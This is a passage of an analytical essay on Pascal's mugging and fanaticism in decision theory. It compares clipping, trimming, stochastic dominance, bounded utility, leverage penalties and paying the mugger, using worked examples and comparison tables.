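The principle More is Better implies that More is the better option, and Simple Separability implies that it is still better once the agent takes the planet into account. It follows that a 0.0095 chance of 1,001,000 lives is better than a 0.0105 chance of 1,000. This is an instance of Anti-Timidity, and a chain of such steps leads to fanaticism.

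An agent that clips and breaks ties by expected utility chooses More when it considers only its own options. When it also counts the planet, it switches to Less, because the planet's own chance of 1,000 lives raises the total probability above ε. An agent that trims makes the same choices. Both satisfy More is Better in this case but violate Simple Separability.

The second derivation replaces More is Better with stochastic dominance. Let Safe create one happy life for certain, and let Risky create 399 with a probability of 0.005 and otherwise none. The distant planet will have no happy lives if Risky would succeed. If Risky would fail, the planet will have some number from 1 to 398, each with a probability of 0.0025. The totals have these probabilities:

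| Total lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 398 | 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with the planet | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Risky, with the planet | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

Risky moves 0.0025 of probability from the worst total to the best, so it dominates Safe. By Simple Separability, Risky is also better without the planet. With enough possible numbers of lives, the same construction works for any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

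Clipping and trimming both assign Safe a value of 1 and Risky a value of 0 when the options are considered alone. With the planet included, they assign Risky exactly 1 unit more than Safe. These operators therefore again respect dominance and reject Simple Separability. An agent that clips changes in value instead satisfies Simple Separability but violates dominance. The planet is the same whichever option the agent chooses, so the agent still prefers Safe, even though Risky dominates Safe once the planet is included.

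An agent that rejects Simple Separability might have to ask an astronomer about a planet it can never reach before deciding whether to help somebody nearby. But the principle is less secure than it looks, because full Separability, which drops the restriction to finitely many outcomes, conflicts with stochastic dominance. Russell's proof compares the St Petersburg game with a worse game that yields one unit less for every result. The St Petersburg game is better both here and on the distant planet, so full Separability implies that two copies of it are better than two copies of the worse game.

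Now suppose the same dime determines the payoffs of both copies of the better game. The worse game uses that dime and also a penny. If the penny lands heads, the copy here pays 1 and the copy on the planet pays twice what one copy of the better game pays, minus 1. If it lands tails, the two copies swap payoffs. Each copy has the right probabilities for the worse game, since it pays 1 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, and so on. Together, the two copies always pay exactly as much as two copies of the better game, so neither pair can be better.

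Kosonen concludes that the argument from dominance fails unless Simple Separability has a justification that does not extend to games with infinitely many outcomes. Russell points out that the irrelevance of distant events cannot be that justification, because it would apply to every game. Someone who clips therefore gives up a principle that anyone who respects dominance must already restrict. Giving it up is still uncomfortable, because the planet reverses the agent's choice even in a finite case with only 399 possible totals.

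### What the agent would do if it knew

Wilkinson describes four costs of avoiding fanaticism. According to Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, people who reject it must decline attractive trade-offs, and must either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt, and they must often fail to rank lotteries as they already know they would if they learned more. Clipping incurs the first two costs at ε. The last two come from an argument about background uncertainty, which Kosonen reconstructs in four steps:

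1. For some uncertain background B, independent of the choice, a small chance of a huge payoff together with B stochastically dominates a sure payoff together with B.
2. By Negative Reflection, if one option is not better than another given any possible answer to a question, it is not better while the question is open. So there must be some exact value of B for which the gamble is better.
3. By Background Independence, a known amount of value elsewhere does not affect which option is better.
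4. The gamble is therefore better than the sure payoff on its own.

The first step is the surprising one, and the Mugging shows how it works. Let B be the value of everything in the universe that the agent's choice does not affect. If the agent refuses to pay, its total reaches a level u whenever B is at least u. If it pays, B usually has to be at least u + 5, but when the mugger delivers, almost any B will do. Paying is thus at least as likely to reach u if

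P(u ≤ B < u + 5) ≤ 10⁻²⁰ × P(B < u + 5).

Paying dominates only if no stretch of 5 units contains more than a 10⁻²⁰ share of all the probability below its upper end.

A normal distribution cannot meet this condition because its lower tail falls too fast, but a Laplace distribution can. The Laplace distribution consists of two exponential curves back to back, and its scale ρ is the distance over which each curve falls by a factor of about 2.7. In the lower half, a stretch of 5 units contains a share of about 5/ρ, and in the upper half the share is smaller. Paying the mugger therefore dominates refusing once ρ reaches about 5 × 10²⁰ units. Beyond that scale, even a median maximiser pays, although it would ignore the mugger if it knew B.

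Clipping and trimming satisfy dominance, at least with a tie-break, and adding a known amount to every outcome raises the values they assign to all options equally. Steps 1 and 3 therefore hold for both operators, and Negative Reflection fails. An agent that clips pays the mugger while it is uncertain about the value of the rest of the universe, even though it knows that it would refuse if it learned the exact value, whatever that was.

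Kosonen's stochastic discounting of final value rejects Background Independence instead. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet with a 0.99 chance of winning $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000. If the agent starts with nothing, it ignores the possible loss and accepts, but if it knows it has $2,000, it counts the loss and refuses. If the agent cares about total value in the world instead of dollars, known facts about ancient Egypt can change its choice in the same way. The method of clipping changes avoids both problems by rejecting dominance, as it did in the planet example.

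However, the argument's three principles cannot all be accepted, because together they imply fanaticism, and fanaticism makes two of them inconsistent with each other. The Petrograd game dominates the St Petersburg game, so it should be better. But whatever the Petrograd game pays, a fanatic would rather have a new St Petersburg ticket, so by Negative Reflection the Petrograd game is not better.

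A fanatic who keeps dominance must therefore also give up Negative Reflection, which exposes them to a money pump. In Kosonen's version, they hold a Petrograd ticket and know that, once they see its result, they will pay $100 to exchange the winnings for a St Petersburg ticket. They therefore pay $50 in advance to cancel the offer. Rejecting Negative Reflection is thus not a problem specific to clipping. However, this fanatic violates it only with games of infinite expected value, whereas an agent that clips violates it with a single finite prize and a background with finite expectation.

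Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continued the debate in *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's defence. The weighted-linear theory they defend elsewhere gives up one of the premises in another way. With the weight 100/(100 + U), an agent prefers 1 unit for certain to a 0.005 chance of any prize. But if the agent knows that 10,000 units exist elsewhere, it prefers the gamble when the prize is large enough, which violates Background Independence.

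### A hundred trades

The arguments so far require some view about distant places or unanswered questions, but Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* assumes much less. It concerns the view that some guaranteed improvement is always better than a small enough shift of probability from any outcome to any better one. This view goes beyond refusing the mugger, because it also covers small changes to risks that are already large. Tarsney thinks people who dislike fanaticism should want the view to cover such changes, since voting and reducing the risk of extinction involve them.

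Tarsney shows that this view is incompatible with three principles:

- **No Best Outcome.** For every outcome, there is a better one.
- **Minimal Dominance.** If one outcome is better than another, getting it for certain is better.
- **Acyclicity.** Preferences never run in a circle.

The proof constructs a chain of lotteries. For a threshold of 0.01, suppose there are 100 equally likely states and the agent starts with 101 units in each. Each trade adds 1 unit in every state but takes away 101 units in a single state, a different one each time. If a certain improvement of 1 unit always outweighs a shift of 0.01 in probability, the agent accepts all 100 trades. In every state it has then gained 100 units and lost 101, so it is left with 100 units for certain. But by Minimal Dominance it prefers the 101 units it started with, so its preferences are cyclic.

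An agent that clips gets the following values along the way:

| Trades made | Outcomes | Clipped value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 for certain | 101 |
| 1 | 1 with probability 0.01; otherwise 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 2 with probability 0.02; otherwise 103 | 100.98 |
| 50 | 50 with probability 0.5; otherwise 151 | 100.5 |
| 98 | 98 with probability 0.98; otherwise 199 | 100.02 |
| 99 | 99 with probability 0.99; otherwise 200 | 99 |
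| 100 | 100 for certain | 100 |

If someone offered the agent each trade separately, it would accept only the first and the last, where the unlikely outcomes lie in a tail. In the other 98, it would refuse a certain improvement because of a 0.01 shift in probability, as an expected utility maximiser would. An agent that trims makes the same choices. Both operators keep all three principles, but as a result they resist fanaticism only at the ends of the distribution.

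An agent that clips changes from what it currently holds accepts every trade, because each has a 0.99 chance of gaining a unit and only a 0.01 chance of losing 100. It resists fanaticism at every step but is certain to end up a unit poorer. Tarsney describes quantile discounting, a more careful rule with the same result. It compares two lotteries point by point along the line and prefers the one that is higher almost everywhere, however far below the other it is elsewhere. He treats cyclic preferences as a serious drawback, but notes that the cycles are very long when the threshold is small. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, every cycle has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so exploiting the agent would take a very long time.

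The chain does not show that anyone should be a fanatic. If an agent can compare every pair of lotteries and its preferences are transitive, it must refuse at least one of the trades, but it could do so and still ignore the mugger. Tarsney prefers to give up the assumption that agents can compare every pair. His agent starts with no preference about the individual trades and treats each choice as settling its preference about that trade. If it accepts the first 99, it is committed to ranking the 99th lottery at least as high as the original 101 units. It prefers the 101 units to the final 100, so it refuses the last trade.

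This only just prevents a loss in every state. The agent starts with 101 units for certain and stops with a 99% chance of 99 units. Tarsney concedes that it might be unreasonable to resist fanaticism as far as consistency allows.

### Stochastic dominance as a complete theory

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) had earlier proposed a theory that needs neither an operator nor a threshold. It holds that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available option stochastically dominates it. On its own, this looks far too weak. A rescuer could choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000, since neither option dominates the other. Background uncertainty supplies the missing constraints, because whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, enough uncertainty of the right kind makes the first stochastically dominate the second.

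Tarsney uses a story about Methuselah to show why uncertainty that has nothing to do with a choice can still matter to it. Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be, can choose 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice is permissible. But suppose a magic box will later add a random number of years, happy or unhappy, to whatever he gets, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, so he can't justify choosing it on that ground. The gamble now gives him a better chance of ending up with at least 100 happy years, or of reaching any other total he might name.

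This theory constrains ordinary gambles tightly and long shots loosely. In one of his examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of the centre of a Laplace distribution, which gives a scale of about 167. The agent can accept an even chance of causing one death in return for a chance p of saving some number of lives. The two columns on the right show when accepting has the higher expected value and when the theory requires it.

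| Lives saved with probability p | Higher expected value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | p above 0.25 | p above about 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | p above 0.00025 | p above about 0.0030 |

The theory is almost the same as maximising expected value for the ordinary gamble, but it lets the agent refuse the long shot until the chance of success is about twelve times what maximising expected value would require.

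Enlarging the prize lowers the probability at which an agent must take the gamble, but only up to a point. When the prize is far larger than the scale ρ of a Laplace background, the agent must give up c units for a chance p of winning it if p is at least about c/ρ. Below that probability, the agent may accept or refuse, however large the prize. In the Mugging, this gives the condition found earlier, that paying is optional if ρ is below about 5 × 10²⁰ and required if ρ is above it.

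A theorem in economics covers gambles in general. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, compare two numbers. The riskiness R of a gamble X is the positive number that solves

E[e^(−X/R)] = 1.

The exponential size S of a background measures how slowly its density rises from the lower tail, and for a Laplace distribution it equals the scale ρ. If a bounded gamble X has a positive expectation and a riskiness R no greater than S, accepting it stochastically dominates refusing it. An even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 has a riskiness of about 110. The riskiness of the Mugging is about 5 × 10²⁰, and it stays about the same if the mugger raises his offer, because e^(−X/R) is already practically zero when he delivers. He can make refusal irrational only by becoming more credible or asking for less.

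The theorem is also relevant to agents that clip changes from a baseline, because they are designed to judge gambles in isolation from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. Any agent that respects dominance must accept the $11 gamble if its wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156. For an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500, the required standard deviation is $7,785. An investor with $100,000 in a share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet 71% of a sample of wealthy bank clients rejected the larger gamble when asked about it. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such gambles either violate dominance or frame them narrowly.

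A theory that uses only dominance has drawbacks. Without background uncertainty, each of the hundred trades is optional, so an agent that considers them one at a time may go from 101 units to 100 without breaking a rule. To avoid this, it has to keep track of its earlier choices, as Tarsney recommends in later work. The theory also violates Simple Separability and Negative Reflection, since a gamble that is optional on its own becomes required when the agent is unsure about distant matters. However, the theory gives sensible answers when expectations are infinite. It requires choosing a 10% chance of an infinite reward over a 1% chance, even though both have infinite expected value, and it permits an agent to choose 100 units over the St Petersburg game.

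The theory's implications for the mugger depend on how uncertain people should be about the value of the universe. Tarsney gives several reasons to think this uncertainty has heavy tails. One is that nobody knows how large the universe is beyond the part we can observe, and a prior that some cosmologists use for its curvature assigns substantial probability to very large volumes. Another is that anyone who gives even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution ends up with heavy tails overall.

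Heavy tails do not determine the scale of the agent's background uncertainty. Tarsney suggests a billion lives as a conservative minimum. At that scale, an agent that counts each life as one unit may ignore a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a prize of any size. But the minimum may be much too low. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe has between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies. If there are a trillion, and the agent's uncertainty about the average galaxy has a scale of half a billion lives, then the scale for the total is 5 × 10²⁰ lives and the agent must pay the mugger.

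## Comparison with bounded utility, sceptical priors and paying the mugger

An agent that respects dominance may still have to pay the mugger if it is uncertain enough about the rest of the universe. This weakens the case for replacing the expectation. An agent can instead keep the expectation and limit utility, distrust enormous promises, refuse muggers as a matter of policy, or pay.

### Bounded utility

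A bounded utility function never rises above some ceiling or falls below some floor. Let U be the value of an outcome on the scale used so far, counted in lives, and let the agent maximise the expectation of

b(U) = U ÷ (1 + |U|/B),

where B is one million. For small amounts, b(U) is almost the same as U. As U grows, b(U) approaches a million but never reaches it, so the agent always prefers more lives to fewer. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests the arctangent for the same purpose, and notes that this approach can handle any gamble over finite populations but not actual infinities.

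In the Mugging, a loss of 5 units counts as almost exactly 5, but the prize of 10³⁰ now counts as slightly less than 10⁶. Accepting therefore scores about 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁶ − 5 = 10⁻¹⁴ − 5, and the agent refuses. Promising more would make almost no difference. To get the 5 units, the mugger would need to raise the probability that he delivers to above about 5 in a million. As Kosonen points out, the agent will still pay him something, here up to 10⁻¹⁴ units, and he could repeat the offer. The St Petersburg game is worth about 19.4 units.

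The great advantage of this response is that the agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The agent also respects stochastic dominance without a tie-breaking rule.

The drawback is that the agent becomes almost indifferent between very large goods. Saving 100 million lives for certain scores 990,099. A 99% chance of saving any larger number scores less than 990,000, so the agent prefers the certain 100 million. Raising B only shifts the problem to larger numbers, because it recurs when the certain option saves a hundred times B lives.

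Kosonen takes two stranger cases from Beckstead and Thomas. In the first, a coin toss will create 10¹⁶ happy lives on heads and give one person a headache on tails. Someone offers to multiply the number of happy lives by any factor, but tails would then bring a second headache. The extra lives together add less than 0.0001 units of utility, so an agent who counts a headache as a thousandth of a life declines. In the second, utility's lower bound has the reverse effect. If heads already brings enough unhappy lives, the agent will accept any number of additional ones in return for a second lollipop on tails.

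The value of the past can also affect the agent's choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that human history has contained a billion units of value and a 10% chance that it has contained none. One option adds a million lives if the past had value, and another adds ten lives if it had none. The first raises expected utility by about 0.9 and the second by 1, so the agent prefers a 10% chance of ten lives to a 90% chance of a million.

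A bound on utility also doesn't protect the agent from wide background uncertainty. If that uncertainty is wide enough for paying the mugger to dominate refusing, an agent with a bounded utility function has to pay too. Its utility is almost certainly so close to the ceiling or the floor already that losing 5 units makes practically no difference to it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent with bounded utility would eventually reach the limit, stop moving and starve, because nothing it did could matter any more. This is a fair objection to a hard cap but not to a function like b, which keeps rising. The essay's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody knows how to set the limit, and the right limit seems to change if the agent's lifespan or the population it cares about grows.

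### What everyone would prefer

Kosonen's own objection to bounded utility is that it can violate Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a lottery is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. She shows that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by total well-being and maximises the expectation of a bounded function of that total.

Suppose Alice can have 10 units of well-being for certain, or take a bet that gives her 30 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The bet is better for her, even if we measure her own good with b. The same coin also determines other people's well-being, whatever Alice does. On heads they have a million units in total, and on tails they have none. At a total of a million, an extra unit adds only a quarter as much utility as it does near zero. Alice's additional 20 units on heads therefore count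 as about 5, while the 10 units she gives up on tails count as 10. The agent chooses the certain 10 units for her, although the bet is better for her and affects nobody else.

Choosing a different bounded function doesn't help. Suppose a fair coin toss would raise or lower Alice's well-being by a fixed amount. If the agent thought the toss at least as good as no toss whatever everyone else's total well-being, each step up in the total would have to add at least as much utility as the step before, and utility would have no ceiling. If the agent never thought the toss better than no toss, utility would have no floor. So the agent must think the toss worse than no toss at some totals and better at others. But other people's well-being doesn't change whether the toss is good for Alice, so at some totals the agent has to overrule her interests.

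This isn't an argument for clipping, because Kosonen shows that discounting small probabilities also violates Ex Ante Pareto. The celebratory gunshot was an example of such a violation, because the risk was negligible for each person but not for the crowd.

### Are the utilities wrong?

Clipping may look like a clumsy way of bounding utility if a bound has the same effect on the mugger and keeps the axioms. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* made an objection of this kind. An agent that clips refuses to give up 1 unit of utility for an ε/2 chance of winning 4/ε. With ε at 0.01, that is a 0.5% chance of 400 units, with an expected payoff of 2. According to the commenter, refusing means that the prize is not worth that much. A utility function is supposed to record this kind of trade-off, so anyone who approves of the refusal should give the prize a lower utility and not change how the expectation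 is calculated. On this view, anyone who really had unbounded utilities would be horrified to pass up a massive gain merely because it was improbable.

Another commenter appealed to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who defined utility as the quantity for which taking expectations is legitimate. By that definition, someone has an unbounded utility function only if some reward would persuade them to pay $100 for a one-in-a-googolplex chance of getting it. (A googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰.) The commenter would not pay for any reward at those odds, and doubted that anyone else would.

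Armstrong replied that people don't have utilities. They have desires, moral sentiments and views about how their values should fit together, which an agent's designer has to turn into numbers. One such view is that the happiness of similar beings should count similarly, which leads directly to an unbounded utility function as the first candidate. He wanted an agent that would follow this function as far as possible without being open to mugging. He also thought people's values are firm for everyday events but tentative for extreme ones, so most people who fixed their values for extreme cases would want to revise them if they had to live with the results.

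The objection is right about some of the operators. Weighted-linear utility with the weight 100/(100 + U) and the geometric expectation are both expected utility with different utilities. But the objection is wrong about clipping. With the same ε, an agent that clips will pay 7 units for a 2% chance of the same 400-unit prize. If the agent were maximising an expectation, that choice would mean that the prize was worth more than 350 units, while the earlier refusal would mean that it was worth less than 200. No utility for the prize fits both choices, so correcting the utilities cannot reproduce what the agent does.

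The two sides therefore disagree about Independence. If rationality requires the axiom, the commenter is right that the agent should change its utilities, but must also say which of the two choices to give up. If utility measures something that exists apart from choices, such as the number of lives saved, the definition doesn't settle the dispute, and the commenter needs an argument for averaging lives in the usual way. Armstrong's reply also has a weakness. Doubts about our values in extreme cases are doubts about the size of the prize, so they apply just as much when the prize is likely, but an agent that clips ignores them completely once the probability is high enough.

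### A limit that moves

Armstrong also defended clipping as a way of bounding utility without choosing the bound in advance. An agent with a bounded utility function averages the same function, b(U), for every lottery, whereas a clipping agent's limits change with the lottery. The table gives the values of four gambles that yield nothing if they fail, with ε = 0.01 and B = 10⁶.

| Gamble | Expected utility | Clipped | Bounded |
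|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ for certain | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰ | just under 10⁶ |
| 2% chance of 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | just under 20,000 |
| 0.5% chance of 400 | 2 | 0 | just under 2 |
| 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Both agents dismiss the last gamble but disagree about the others. The clipping agent gives full value to a vast prize that is reasonably likely, so it suits someone who thinks every life counts equally, while the bounded agent suits someone who buys insurance, because it gives nearly full value to a modest prize that is unlikely.

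### Priors that shrink with the promise

A sceptical prior leaves utility unbounded and makes the probability fall as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes and expands that comment. If a mugger controls the fate of 20 quadrillion people, very few of those people can be in a position to decide it. An agent should therefore start with a probability of about 1 in 20 quadrillion that it is the one who decides. This is now called a leverage penalty. If the probability of affecting N people is at most 1/N, the expected number of people affected is at most 1, however many people the mugger claims, so the agent keeps its 5 units.

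Someone who accepts the leverage penalty has to say that the probability stated in the Mugging is ten billion times too high. If that probability is correct, the penalty gives no reason to refuse.

The same reasoning discourages some sensible projects. The essay points out that fixing global warming could benefit trillions of future people, so humanity would have to start with odds of trillions to one against being able to fix it. And if the universe contains infinitely many people, everybody might be able to affect a vast number of them.

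The essay nevertheless recommends a linear penalty of this kind. A slower fall in probability would not stop the mugger, and the essay rejects a faster one because the mugger could ask for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once. Each small promise would then be much more credible than the large one, so the agent might accept all the small deals and refuse an equivalent large one. A linear penalty does not prevent this reversal, although the essay claims it does. If the probability is 1/N, every promise has an expected payoff of 1, whatever its size. An agent will then refuse to pay 5 units for the whole promise but will pay 0.0025 units for each of 2,000 instalments. It can avoid this by judging the instalments together, since they all depend on the same man's honesty, but that solution works equally well for a steeper penalty.

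Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a related correction to estimates of how much good an action will do. Suppose that, before seeing an estimate, the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. If the estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of e, the adjusted value is

X × s² ÷ (s² + e²).

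A wild guess may well have an error about as large as the guess. With e equal to X, the adjusted value rises to s/2 when X equals s, and then falls towards zero. If s is 100, an estimate of 10¹⁰ units for paying the mugger shrinks to about a millionth of a unit. Karnofsky doesn't think a huge payoff disqualifies an action, since a well-supported estimate has a small error and the adjustment changes it little. But the formula shrinks wild guesses this much largely because it uses the normal distribution, whose tails are extremely thin. With s at 100, a true value of 10¹⁰ is 100 million standard deviations from the centre, and its prior probability is less than 1 in 10 to the power 10¹⁵.

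### Evidence that cannot help

Yudkowsky later saw a problem with probabilities this small. In his post *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, using the powers of a "Matrix Lord". Someone who gives his claim a probability below one in a googolplex should apparently still disbelieve it after the stranger conjures up a giant silhouette.

By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. If there is always a one-in-a-billion chance of hallucinating whatever one seems to see, nothing one sees can multiply the odds by more than about a billion, which makes no noticeable difference to a prior of one in a googolplex.

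However, it greatly affects the choice. Under a linear penalty, the expected number of lives saved begins at 1, and evidence that multiplies the odds by ten raises it to about 10. The agent is still practically certain that the stranger is lying, but it now pays him the 5 units. Ordinary doubts about magic increase the evidence he needs, but the amount does not grow with the size of his promise. A linear penalty makes the agent too reluctant to change its beliefs, yet still fairly easy to mug. A much steeper penalty would stop it from paying, but would also make it ignore a real opportunity to save a googolplex of lives, however good the evidence.

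*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the EA Forum, defends dogmatism, here meaning extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It treats it as obvious that keeping one's wallet is rational, and presents dogmatism as the most promising way to justify doing so, given what Beckstead and Thomas proved about the alternatives. The post acknowledges that dogmatic priors don't remove recklessness entirely, since an agent might still take some long shots.

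Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a recent preprint on the design of AI agents, uses the same limit on evidence to set a threshold for Smith's version of discounting. He proposes that an agent ignore any hypothesis less probable than a catastrophic failure of its own reasoning or perception, and mentions figures of 10⁻¹⁰ or less for the probability of such a failure. He argues that a failure would always explain any evidence for the hypothesis better than the hypothesis itself. That holds only if a failure would produce the evidence about as reliably as the hypothesis would. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and would produce what the agent observes one time in a million, while a hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻¹² predicts exactly that observation. The hypothesis is then 10,000 times more probable than a failure. The proposal gives a reason for choosing one ε over another,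 which most thresholds proposed since Buffon lack, but it doesn't fix the other faults of ignoring outcomes one at a time.

### Complexity and divergence

Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that if an agent has unbounded utility and a prior based on complexity, the expected utility of every action can be undefined. The proof assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and that these probabilities do not shrink faster than every computable function as hypotheses become more complex. It also assumes that the agent's utility is a computable function of its observations.

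This is the mechanism that Yudkowsky's mugger exploited, applied to all hypotheses at once. For each N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a hypothesis that an action will produce 2ᴺ units of utility. A program can specify N in about 2 log₂ N bits, including the bits that mark where the number ends. If each extra bit halves the prior, the hypothesis has a probability roughly proportional to 1/N², and it contributes a term roughly proportional to 2ᴺ/N² to the expectation. These terms grow without limit, so the sum cannot converge. Similar hypotheses about losses contribute equally large negative terms.

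A steeper penalty on program length won't stop this if the penalty is computable. The largest number that a program of a given length can print before it halts grows faster than any computable function of the length, so some short programs always describe payoffs too large for the penalty to offset. The problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent already gives some probability to every promise a mugger could make.

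A bounded utility function avoids the problem because the expectation of a bounded quantity always converges. Clipping and trimming also avoid it because they use only the quantiles between two cuts, which every distribution has. A leverage penalty might avoid it too, but only by making the prior depend on the size of the stakes as well as on complexity.

Under Armstrong's post, one commenter described bounded utility as a special case of letting probabilities fall faster than utilities rise, and thought neither was a solution until someone could calculate the bound or the rate. If the bound is too low or the probabilities fall too steeply, the agent gives up gains that some people think extremely worthwhile, such as humanity's expansion across the universe. Another commenter replied that a prior only rules out the troublesome bet. Someone who would refuse to pay $100 even if the odds really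 were one in a googolplex cannot be refusing because they believe such odds never arise. That seems correct, so a sceptical prior cannot replace a view about how to weigh small probabilities.

### Refusing as a policy

Armstrong also wanted to resist because an agent known to pay muggers will attract more of them. An expected utility maximiser, though, would just count the extra muggings as a further loss. Suppose the agent cannot tell muggers apart, and paying the first will bring M impostors who each take 5 units. The first offer is worth about 10¹⁰ units, so paying everyone is still better than refusing everyone unless M is about two billion or more. The mugger could make up for even that many impostors by promising more. A firm policy of refusal would protect the agent, but maximising expected utility gives it no reason to adopt one.

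Armstrong's critic denied that unbounded utility would lead anyone to pay a mugger, because there are much better ways to seek an enormous payoff. If 5 units spent on research had a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing the same 10³⁰, the agent should spend them on research instead. Armstrong saw no reason to assume that a better option would exist. The critic answered that the story is no longer persuasive if better options are ruled out. The agent would have to be certain that nothing else in the future could yield as much as the mugger promises, yet be unsure about the mugger. Paying might be reasonable for an agent in that unusual position.

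This explains well why a sensible fanatic would refuse to pay a mugger in the street. The agent is no less fanatical, though, since it now gives the 5 units to research that will almost certainly fail. It will also care about tiny differences in probability between long shots. If the chance of winning 10³⁰ units is greater by 10⁻²¹ for one use of the money than for another, that difference is worth a billion units, far more than any ordinary benefit of either.

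### Paying

The last response is to maximise expected utility and pay the mugger. *On expected utility, part 2* explains why it can be reasonable to choose an option that will probably fail. It compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The essay sets fanaticism aside, but its arguments help to explain why someone might pay.

One argument concerns an urn with 100 balls, in which drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It makes no difference whether Bob, one of the 1,000, is saved by ball 1 or ball 2, since the two are equally likely to be drawn. So we can move Bob to ball 2, Sally to ball 3, and so on, until every ball saves ten people. The draw is then certain to save ten people, which is plainly better than saving one.

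The argument also applies to the Mugging. Let the urn hold 10²⁰ balls, one of which saves 10³⁰ people. We can move these people one at a time to other balls until every ball saves 10¹⁰, without changing anyone's chance of being saved. An agent that clips at 0.01 scores the first arrangement at 0 and the last at 10¹⁰, so it cannot be indifferent to all the moves. An agent with a bounded utility function cannot be indifferent to them all either, because saving one more person adds less utility on a ball that already saves many others.

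The essay also appeals to the preferences of the people in danger. If 1,000 people are drowning and the agent saves one at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each of them a 1% chance, so all of them want the agent to take it. Likewise, suppose 10³⁰ people are in danger, and an agent that refuses the mugger will use its 5 units to save five of them at random. Each person's chance is then 5 × 10⁻³⁰. If the agent pays, each has a chance of 10⁻²⁰, which is two billion times as high. Ex Ante Pareto therefore favours paying, but under both clipping and bounded utility the agent refuses, even though every person affected would prefer it to pay.

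The essay notes that its reasoning leads to fanaticism if utility is unbounded. It treats this as a red flag and one reason to be interested in bounded utility, rather than as a proof of fanaticism. It also remarks that Pascal's mugging, unlike a draw from a very large urn, involves an adversary and a tiny probability that somebody has more or less made up.

Kosonen's dialogue *Pascal's Hell* shows how bad the results of accepting such offers can be. Satan offers to toss a coin. On heads he will create a vast number of happy planets, and on tails everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. He admits that even if people accept all 20 million offers, the chance of even one head is one in a googolplex. He then corrects this to a far smaller chance, but adds more planets to compensate. Pascal accepts. He can say each time that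 the future is still excellent in expectation, but humanity almost certainly faces a billion years of torture.

The case also undermines the usual argument that maximising expected utility gives better results in the long run. Here, refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better even over a billion years. Someone who accepts fanaticism has to defend the expectation on other grounds, such as the axioms or the interests of the people at stake. Those grounds are respectable, but few people would still find them sufficient after fifty years.

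### The responses side by side

The table compares the responses on the same tests. The first test is the Mugging itself, and the next column gives the number of independent offers at which an agent choosing a whole policy starts to pay. The background uncertainty column shows what happens when a single mugging is combined with an unrelated 2% chance of 10⁴⁰ units. Clipping and trimming use ε = 0.01, bounded utility uses b with B = 10⁶, and the leverage penalty replaces the stated probability with 10⁻³⁰. The table omits commitments and better routes because they don't change the value of the gamble.

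| Response | One mugging | Pays from | St Petersburg | Background uncertainty | Independence | Stochastic dominance | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded expected utility | pays | 1 offer | infinite | pays | finite lotteries only | yes, if expectations are finite | none |
| Bounded utility | refuses | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 19.4 | refuses | yes | yes | B and the shape of b |
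| Leverage penalty | refuses | never | infinite, if the coin is fair | refuses | finite lotteries only | yes, if expectations are finite | rate of the penalty |
| Clipped expectation | refuses | about 10¹⁸ | 8 | pays | no | with a tie-break | ε |
| Trimmed expectation | refuses | about 10¹⁸ | 6.8 | pays | no | with a tie-break | ε |
| Median | refuses | about 7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | refuses | no | with a tie-break | choice of quantile |
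| Squared probabilities | refuses | about 5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 | pays | no | yes, if values are finite | the function r |
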